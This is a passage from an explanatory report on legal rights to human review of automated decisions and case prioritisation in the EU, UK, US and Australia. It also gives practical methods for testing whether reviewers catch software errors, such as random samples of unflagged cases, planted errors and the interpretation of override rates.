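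The fictional council with the eviction letter could use its log to meet this standard. It could tell the tenant his letter's score for "eviction or homelessness", the threshold the letter missed, and the lower threshold that applied before 1 June. He could understand that without technical training, and he would know what to complain about. Giving him a language model's own stated reason for the label instead would be risky.

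If the label isn't a decision under Article 22, the council need not explain its logic in this way. The tenant can still use the general right of access to ask for a copy of his personal data, including the label and score attached to his name. This is probably the most useful right for someone who suspects misrouting, but he can't get the score if the council never stored it or has already deleted it.

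### Whether Article 22 has changed

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, but the EU has not done so. (The amendment of July 2026 concerned the AI Act.) The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would replace the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. According to PPC Land, the new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would let an organisation automate a decision even if a person could have taken it.

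Governments seem to have dropped this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of that position, lists many changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. One listed change could affect complainants by letting organisations treat an access request as excessive if they can show an abusive intention behind it.

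None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start only after the Parliament has agreed its own position. Those talks could restore the Commission's version.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK has moved further from the EU rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, and the safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026.

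- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with legal or similarly significant effects.
- Article 22B restricts solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for all solely automated significant decisions. People must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
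- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect.

An organisation that doesn't use sensitive data therefore no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can automate a refusal of credit, for instance, if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides the safeguards. EU law requires a person to be involved before the decision is made, unless an exception applies, whereas UK law may not require one until somebody complains.

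Benefit claims often contain health data, so the stricter Article 22B could easily apply to them. If a missing flag counted as a decision, the article would matter for the DWP's urgent message flag, which is meant to identify signs of self-harm. The department does not think a missing flag is a decision. A claimant could cite SCHUFA, but UK courts do not have to follow EU judgments given after 2020, though they can take them into account.

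The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, issued its guidance on these rules as a draft. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 29 May 2026, so anyone relying on the guidance should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. According to Dechert's summary, which concerns recruitment, the ICO expects employers to assess thoroughly how much people are involved in decisions, and to be cautious about letting a tool make the final decision when it could just analyse candidates' data. The ICO also thinks that general information, or a link to another company's privacy policy, is unlikely to tell applicants enough.

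The safeguards in Article 22C don't apply where a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if software strongly influenced it. If an official reads a claim properly and refuses it partly because a tool rated it high-risk, the claimant has no right under these articles to be told about the rating. She may have a right of appeal, but she would be arguing her case without knowing that the rating had counted against her.

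### The duty to inquire

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of English public law fills part of this gap. The rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The local council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to all. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

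The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

Huq applies this to an official who relies on software. When a recommendation materially influences a decision, the official or the authority should inquire into the facts of the case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it needs to know about it. On this argument, an authority that treated the lack of an urgent flag as a sign that a claimant was safe would need to know what proportion of urgent messages the tool misses. The DWP's published recall figure suggests it misses about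 one in five.

The argument extends settled law only slightly, and a case in a related field gives it some support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. That ruling rested on an equality statute, but the force had likewise trusted a tool without checking it enough.

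The duty is weak, however. Huq explains that the authority itself decides what to look into, and a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, not merely because a further check would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that such a lenient standard is adequate for AI. Huq replies that the standard can stay the same, because when an authority depends heavily on a system, it needs information about the system's reliability to make a rational decision. A judge might accept that argument and still find a short test report sufficient.

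The duty applies only to public bodies, so it doesn't help with a bank or an employer. Claimants usually enforce it through judicial review, which in England they must normally start within three months. The woman who complained after four months would be late, unless she could show that the agency was still failing to deal with her letter. It is also unclear whether a clerk who files a letter under "change of address" has exercised any power. It may be easier to challenge the manager who approved the sorter, on the ground that nobody asked how often it misfiled requests for help.

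### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

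Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every case. For an ambulance triage tool, a supervisor who watches the tool and can switch it off might be enough, even if nobody rechecks a call that the tool graded as routine. The article also doesn't give the caller a right to demand a review.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer takes a decision based on output from a system on the high-risk list, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an official took the decision, so Article 86 is broader than GDPR Article 22 on this point. Articles 22A to 22D contain no equivalent right.

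Article 86 is narrower in other ways. It entitles people to an explanation but not to a second decision, and it doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It covers only systems on the high-risk list, which would include the ranking of benefit claims but probably not the mail sorter. The duties for systems on that list start only in December 2027, so people probably can't make much use of Article 86 before then.

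### Platform workers and online platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers drivers, couriers and others who get work through an app, is much more specific. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a worker's request for a review within two weeks. If these rules had been in force in 2018, there would have been little room to argue about whether a brief suspension was significant enough to need a human decision.

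The directive also covers routing, because its definition of an automated system includes one that affects access to assignments. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that such a system took or supported, so a courier who suddenly gets only long, badly paid trips could ask why. These rights apply to self-employed workers as well as employees. In a country that misses the deadline, however, a courier can't rely on the directive directly against a private company.

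Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically. Users then have at least six months to complain through the platform's internal system. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

Users can complain about some decisions that closely resemble prioritisation. If a platform pushes a user's post down the feed because it thinks the post breaks its rules, the user can complain and get a decision that staff have supervised. The user has no such right if the ordinary ranking puts the post just as far down because the software predicts that few people will like it, even though the post loses readers in both cases.

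### Federal and Californian rules

The United States has no general federal right to human review of an automated decision. The clearest duties are in credit, where a lender that rejects an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under federal rules, failing to reach a qualifying score is not an adequate reason. If a credit report contributed to the rejection, the applicant can also dispute errors in it. A lender can meet all these duties without a person reviewing the application.

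In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a state to offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. The ruling is much less useful to an applicant whose claim is waiting in a slow queue.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. Agencies should give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Officials can waive the requirements. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a claimant probably can't enforce it in court.

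California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, go further. Their rules on automated decision technology apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The business must tell people beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request, and let people opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

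These Californian rules don't apply when a person is involved in a business's decision in the way the regulations require. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The requirements don't include a minimum review time, so a reviewer with a minute for each case might technically qualify, although she probably couldn't analyse much. The rules also cover the allocation of work to employees, but they don't apply to public agencies.

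Of these laws, only a separate Californian statute explicitly bars software from causing delay. Since January 2025, a health insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and a licensed professional must make that judgement. If software sent a patient's treatment request to a slow queue because it rated the treatment as probably unnecessary, the patient, unlike a European claimant, would not have to argue that a delay can count as a decision.

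### What triggers each duty

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Does routing alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An exception, plus human intervention and a way to contest | Only if the label or rank in effect causes a serious loss; unsettled |
| GDPR right to an explanation (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | The same | An intelligible account of how the system reached the result | As for Article 22 |
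| GDPR general right of access | The organisation holds data about the person | A copy of the data, including a stored label or score | Yes |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Only if it has a significant effect; unsettled |
| *Tameside* duty | A public body exercises a power | Reasonable inquiries, arguably including whether the software is reliable | Probably not, though approving the system might |
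| AI Act Article 14 | A high-risk system | People who can oversee and override it | No, unless the labels feed a high-risk system |
| AI Act Article 86 | A harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's part in the decision | Usually not for mail; yes for some rankings |
| Platform Work Directive | An automated system takes or supports a decision about a platform worker | An explanation; a human decision before suspension or removal | Yes for an explanation of how work is allocated |
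| Digital Services Act Article 20(6) | A complaint about a platform's restriction of content or an account | A decision supervised by qualified staff | Only if the platform demotes content for breaking rules |
| US federal credit rules | A refusal of credit | Specific reasons | No |
| US federal memorandum | AI output is a principal basis for a significant government decision | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Only if the routing has a significant effect |
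| California privacy regulations | Software replaces human judgement in a listed significant decision | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or appeal | Yes for allocating work to employees; otherwise rarely |
| California health insurance law | Software assesses medical necessity | A licensed professional makes the judgement | Yes, if it delays care on those grounds |

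## How to design human review and test that it works

Most laws that require a person to take part in a decision let the organisation choose when that person looks at a case, what they see and how long they have. It can easily end up with a reviewer who signs everything and rarely finds a mistake. How much the review protects people depends on where it comes in the process, what the reviewer can change and how many errors they catch. Two fairly cheap tests can measure the errors that get through.

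### When a person should look

A person can examine a case before the software's output takes effect, soon afterwards, when someone objects, or as part of a random sample.

| Review | Suits cases where | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before action | A mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and the case can wait | Everyone waits longer, and busy reviewers skim |
| After action, by a deadline | Waiting is dangerous or costly, and someone can still undo the action | Some harm may happen before the check |
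| On objection | The person can see the mistake, and the organisation can repair it | People who don't know about the mistake never object |
| Random sample | The organisation needs to know how often the system fails | Almost nobody's own case gets a check |

The reply that wrongly told a part-time worker he had no claim needed human review before it was sent, because he was unlikely to write again. Waiting one more day for the right answer would have done him little harm.

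An ambulance service can't hold every call until a second person confirms the software's grade, so the grade should take effect at once and a clinician should recheck it within minutes. Calls graded as routine should be rechecked first, because a patient whose heart attack is graded as routine may die, while grading a sprained ankle as urgent wastes a journey.

A wrong mail label is easy to undo on the first day but not after three weeks. Any review that happens after the system has acted therefore needs a deadline, based on how soon a mistake could cause harm rather than on when staff usually have time.

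An organisation can also automate favourable decisions and leave unfavourable ones to people. A benefits agency, for example, might let software approve simple claims but have an official decide every refusal. Claimants are unlikely to complain about wrong approvals, so the agency would have to check a sample of approvals to find the mistakes.

Reviewing cases properly before action takes a lot of staff time. If checking a drafted reply against the person's circumstances takes four minutes, 400 drafts a day need nearly 27 hours of work, or four full-time reviewers. If an agency gives the job to one clerk, that clerk can only skim the drafts. The agency would do better to send most people a plain acknowledgement and give the clerk the 100 drafts in which a mistake would do the most harm.

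Many organisations have staff review only the cases that the software flagged. This can remove false alarms but can't find cases that the software missed. If DWP case managers judged every flagged journal message perfectly, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at about 80%. Reviewing only the cases with low scores leaves a similar gap. A random sample can include the cases that these methods miss, because the software has no influence over which cases a person sees.

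### How often reviewers miss errors

The most relevant evidence on automated replies comes from a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary-care doctors, from 13 sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, each handled 18 patient messages that came with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each doctor corrected them before "sending" the reply.

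The errors in the AI drafts were false statements or omissions that could harm the patient, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it adequately. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental effort.

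These figures also imply that at least four doctors edited each erroneous draft but left the error in, because at least 13 failed to fix it and only seven to nine sent it untouched. An organisation that counts edited drafts as checked drafts would have counted those reviews as successes.

Twenty doctors from one hospital system is a small sample. They may have taken less care because no real patient would read the reply, or more care because they knew researchers were watching.

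Studies of live systems are more reassuring in one respect, because they show that clinicians don't accept every draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 healthcare staff in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at one hospital started from the draft in 58% of cases, and that physicians who used a meaningful part of it kept about 86% of its text. But these studies measured how much of the text clinicians used, and a doctor who rewrites the opening paragraph may still miss a wrong dose in the third. Drafts can also leave things out. Patient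 Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often lacked clinical context. A missing fact is probably harder for a reviewer to notice than a false one, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

Training doesn't reliably stop people from being misled by bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for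 the doctors whose advice was sound. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't measure whether doctors would do better without any.

People may defer to advice whether it comes from software or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands on advice to public officials and found no evidence that participants followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. If that holds generally, replacing the software with a senior colleague's suggestions would not make the reviewer more alert.

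### What helps reviewers catch more

The simplest remedy is to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as an error. This extra work made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many casework systems have the same flaw: approving a label takes one click, while changing it opens a form with a compulsory comment box. Choosing from a short menu of reasons takes the clerk much less effort.

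Beck and colleagues also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. The team member most enthusiastic about AI may therefore be the wrong choice of reviewer.

Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that force people to think in this way before they accept advice. Participants who used them relied less on wrong advice than those who got the advice with a simple explanation, but they liked these designs least. The method also loses most of the time that the software saves, so it suits serious cases and samples better than a whole day's post.

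Such measures can also lead people to reject correct advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of discouraging over-reliance on a language model with 400 people who worked on logic questions and estimates. Participants answered first, then saw the model's advice and answered again. The measures reduced over-reliance, but participants generally became no better at telling good advice from bad, which suggests that they also rejected some correct advice. A banner saying "AI can make mistakes" is therefore a weak safeguard, because it doesn't help the reviewer identify which drafts contain mistakes.

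Reviewers also need independent evidence to compare the output with, since people in the *Hearsay* experiment who saw only the record missed most of the alterations. A clerk can check a draft against the original letter, the payment history and the current guidance, but without them can judge little more than whether it sounds right.

### Does a weak reviewer do more harm than none?

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring some form of human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that most of them assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, although research suggests that they often can't. He also argued that such policies can do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed or contested tool by saying that an official makes the final decision,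 and when the tool fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official.

He proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and approve the agency's case. He did not propose removing people from decisions.

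There is also good evidence that human review can work, including with software that prioritises calls. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children would be investigated was 20% for the algorithm alone and 9% for the staff. The smaller gap shows that staff didn't simply follow the algorithm, though it doesn't prove that they were right more often.

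Allegheny's staff had much more information than most reviewers. They had heard the caller or read the report, and they could look up the family's history, so a strange score stood out. A clerk who sees only a label and a draft lacks that information. An agency therefore can't assume that its own reviewers will do as well as Allegheny's and has to test them, which fits Green's proposal.

A weak reviewer is better than none if the agency would have used the software anyway. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, for example, the people those errors would have affected are better off. But if the agency got approval for the software only by promising that a person would check everything, that promise has exposed people to the two-thirds of errors that get through. Agencies seldom say which is the case. Asking them to publish, before launch, the share of errors their reviewers catch would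 help either way, and is much quicker to arrange than the public approval Green also wants.

### An assessor who cannot change the result

In Australia, a trained assessor interviews an older person who wants government-funded care at home and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the priority category. The assessor knows the case but has no authority over either result. HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department describes the tool as a process based on written rules, not artificial intelligence.

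The funding level determines how much money people get, and the priority category determines how long they wait for it. The eight levels range from about $10,700 to $78,100 a year, and an error of one level makes a difference of $5,300 to $20,000 (Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*). At the end of June 2026, everyone classed as urgent had funding within a month, while medium-priority applicants waited five to six months and standard ones seven to eight (Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies*).

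HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the tool's results. The government removed that power before the tool became mandatory in November 2025. Formally, an official still makes the decision. Internal emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) state that "assessment delegates" decide the classification but must follow the method in the rules, which for home care is the algorithm.

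Assessors who believe a result is wrong therefore can't correct it, and the older person has to ask for a review. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, gives a higher count of 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. (These add up to 541, so 65 outcomes are missing.)

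The department changed the result in 132 of the 224 cases (59%) where it reached a view on the merits. Reviews that happen only when someone objects can't supply the tool's error rate, because people with doubtful results are the most likely to ask for a review, and many frail people won't start a dispute. For the same reason, the 989 requests can't be treated as the total number of errors among the more than 200,000 assessments the department completed in 2024–25.

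The department has blamed assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. A wrong answer in the interview does produce a wrong level, but an assessor who enters every answer correctly and gets an absurd result has no power to act on it. Blaming assessors for such results is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

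The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's results (EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026)). One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs (SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*). The department also hadn't checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have (UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*), which matters if they are to get the power to override results.

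The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or how often they were wrong. The department pointed to 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but he replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool. The error rate is therefore still unknown. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes (Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*), but these don't give an error rate without the number of cases checked. Experienced clinicians could measure how often the algorithm is wrong by reassessing a few hundred people, chosen at random, without seeing its results.

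He recommended a law that lets delegates override a result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The Senate had already passed a similar bill on 2 July (Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026)). In August the governing Labor party, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, moved to shut down debate on the bill in that chamber. A Senate committee called for the same change in November, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), so assessors still lacked the power a year after the tool became mandatory.

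Explaining the government's objection, Senator Anita Green argued that an unfettered discretion to override "would actually risk undermining fairness" and would slow access to care (Aged Care Insite). Overrides can indeed be unfair. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions, Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar risk score. But the government can manage that risk without banning overrides. It could require a recorded reason for each one, have a second clinician check a sample, and compare overrides across regions and groups of applicants.

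Instead, the government plans a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It also has an escalation process for complex cases. Liao reports that this process lets assessors change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. This could do some harm, because an assessor who can reach a sensible result only by changing the answers has a reason to record answers that aren't quite true. An override leaves the answers intact and shows that a person disagreed with the result. Referring a case also takes effort, and Beck and colleagues' results suggest that busy assessors will refer fewer cases than they should.

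The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

### Testing what the software failed to flag

For example, reviewers could check a random sample of the messages that the DWP's urgent message flag did not pick out. If one message in a hundred is urgent, as assumed earlier, about 0.21% of the unflagged messages are urgent, so a sample of 3,000 should contain about six urgent ones. Reading all 3,000 at a minute each would take one person 50 hours.

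If the readers find no missed urgent messages, the assumed rate of 0.21% is probably wrong, because a true rate that high would produce this result less than one time in 500. But the agency can't conclude that there are no missed messages. It can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size, here 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of 3,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. With about 1.9 million unflagged messages a month, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,900 missed urgent messages. Doubling the sample would halve the limit.

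Suppose they find six. The best estimate of the miss rate is then 0.2%, or about 3,800 missed messages a month, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.44%. The tool's recall would be about 81%, with a range of roughly 66% to 92%. That range is too wide to detect a small improvement since last year, but it would rule out a recall of 50%. If the department repeated the exercise every month and nothing else changed, the range would narrow considerably within a year.

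The sample has to be random, because the first 3,000 messages on a Monday, or those a manager can easily find, may differ from the rest. Readers should not know what the software decided, because someone who knows that every message is unflagged will expect to find nothing urgent. Mixing in some flagged messages and hiding all the flags deals with this. A second reader should go through at least part of the sample, since the first reader, like the software, will miss some urgent messages.

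An agency can learn more from the same amount of reading if it samples more heavily from messages just below the threshold and weights each group's results by the group's size. Suppose 100,000 unflagged messages scored just below the threshold and 1,796,000 scored lower. Staff read 1,500 from each group and find 30 urgent messages in the first and one in the second. That gives an estimate of 2,000 urgent messages in the first group and about 1,200 in the second, or 3,200 in all. Pooling the samples without weighting would give a rate of 31 in 3,000 and a total of nearly 20,000, about six times the weighted estimate.

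When the readers find an urgent message, somebody has to help the person who sent it, so the sampling has to take place within days of the messages' arrival rather than at the end of the year.

### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can test the software by checking a sample of unflagged cases, and test its reviewers by planting known errors for them to find, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags to keep screeners alert.

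1. Take real cases with personal details changed, and alter the label, the rank or the draft so that it is clearly wrong.
2. Mix them into the reviewers' normal work, on busy days as well as quiet ones.
3. Intercept every test case before it can reach a member of the public or change a record.
4. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrected that error, whatever else they edited.
5. Count how often reviewers changed correct outputs to wrong ones.

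Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. The organisation can be fairly confident that its reviewers miss more than a quarter of errors like these, but not that they catch most of them, because the interval includes rates below half. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 in the next round, after a training course, the improvement may be due to chance. With 200 planted errors and the same 60% catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

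The calculation assumes that the 50 results are independent. The true uncertainty is greater if one careless reviewer handled half of them, or if 40 of the errors were wrong dates. The test errors should resemble the mistakes the software makes, and some should be omissions, such as a draft that leaves out the exception that applies to the person. A test that uses only typing errors won't show how well staff catch the software's mistakes.

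How often the errors appear also matters. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking as hard. A test in which a fifth of the drafts contain errors, roughly the proportion in the simulation with doctors, could therefore overstate the performance of reviewers who normally see one error in a hundred drafts. Planting a few errors a week for several months gives a more accurate result than a single test day.

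Reviewers can cancel out much of the benefit of review by introducing errors into correct drafts. Suppose software drafts 1,000 replies, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers catch and fix 60% of the errors, leaving 20. If they also spoil 2% of the 950 correct drafts, they add 19 errors, and 39 wrong replies go out. Reviewing all 1,000 drafts has then reduced the number of wrong replies by only 11.

Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. If a manager uses the first results to discipline people, reviewers will probably start looking for planted cases instead of reading letters. The results are more useful for judging whether anyone could do the job with the current workload, screen and guidance.

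### What an override rate can't show

Organisations often quote the share of outputs that staff override as evidence that their reviewers are independent. This share is easy to calculate from a log, but it can be the same in very different situations. In each of these three offices, staff review 1,000 labels and override 20.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the software got wrong | 20 | 100 | 20 |
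| Wrong labels that staff corrected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Right labels that staff changed to wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong labels after review | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Office A has excellent reviewers, office B's reviewers miss four errors in five, and office C would be better off without reviewers. A change in the override rate is equally hard to interpret, because overrides fall both when the software improves and when staff stop checking.

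The same goes for the share of drafts that staff reject. The software in the New York study drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so a high number of unused drafts may not show whether clinicians read them critically.

An override rate becomes useful when the organisation also knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose a random sample shows that a classifier mislabels 3% of letters. A clerk who corrected every wrong label would have no overrides in only about one in 440 batches of 200 letters. If the log shows several clerks with such a batch every week, they are missing errors.

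Other patterns in the log can suggest rubber-stamping, meaning approval without a real check, but each of them can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve cases in a few seconds | The cases are short or very familiar | See whether longer letters take longer |
| Nearly every decision has the same reason | The menu offers few choices, or one fault is common | Read some of the cases behind that reason |
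| Overrides disappear on busy days | Busy days bring simpler letters | Plant the same errors on busy and quiet days |

Review time is the best place to start, because it can show that a reviewer didn't check a draft properly. A 300-word letter and a 150-word draft take about two minutes to read, so someone who approved the draft after eight seconds didn't read both. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a proper check, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

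A fall in overrides under load is the most worrying of the three. If a team overrides 3% of labels on days with 100 letters per clerk and almost none on days with 400, the clerks have probably stopped really reviewing labels on busy days, when the queues do the most damage. Telling them to be more careful is unlikely to change this, but giving them fewer letters might. The organisation can test this by cutting the quota for a month and planting another 50 errors.
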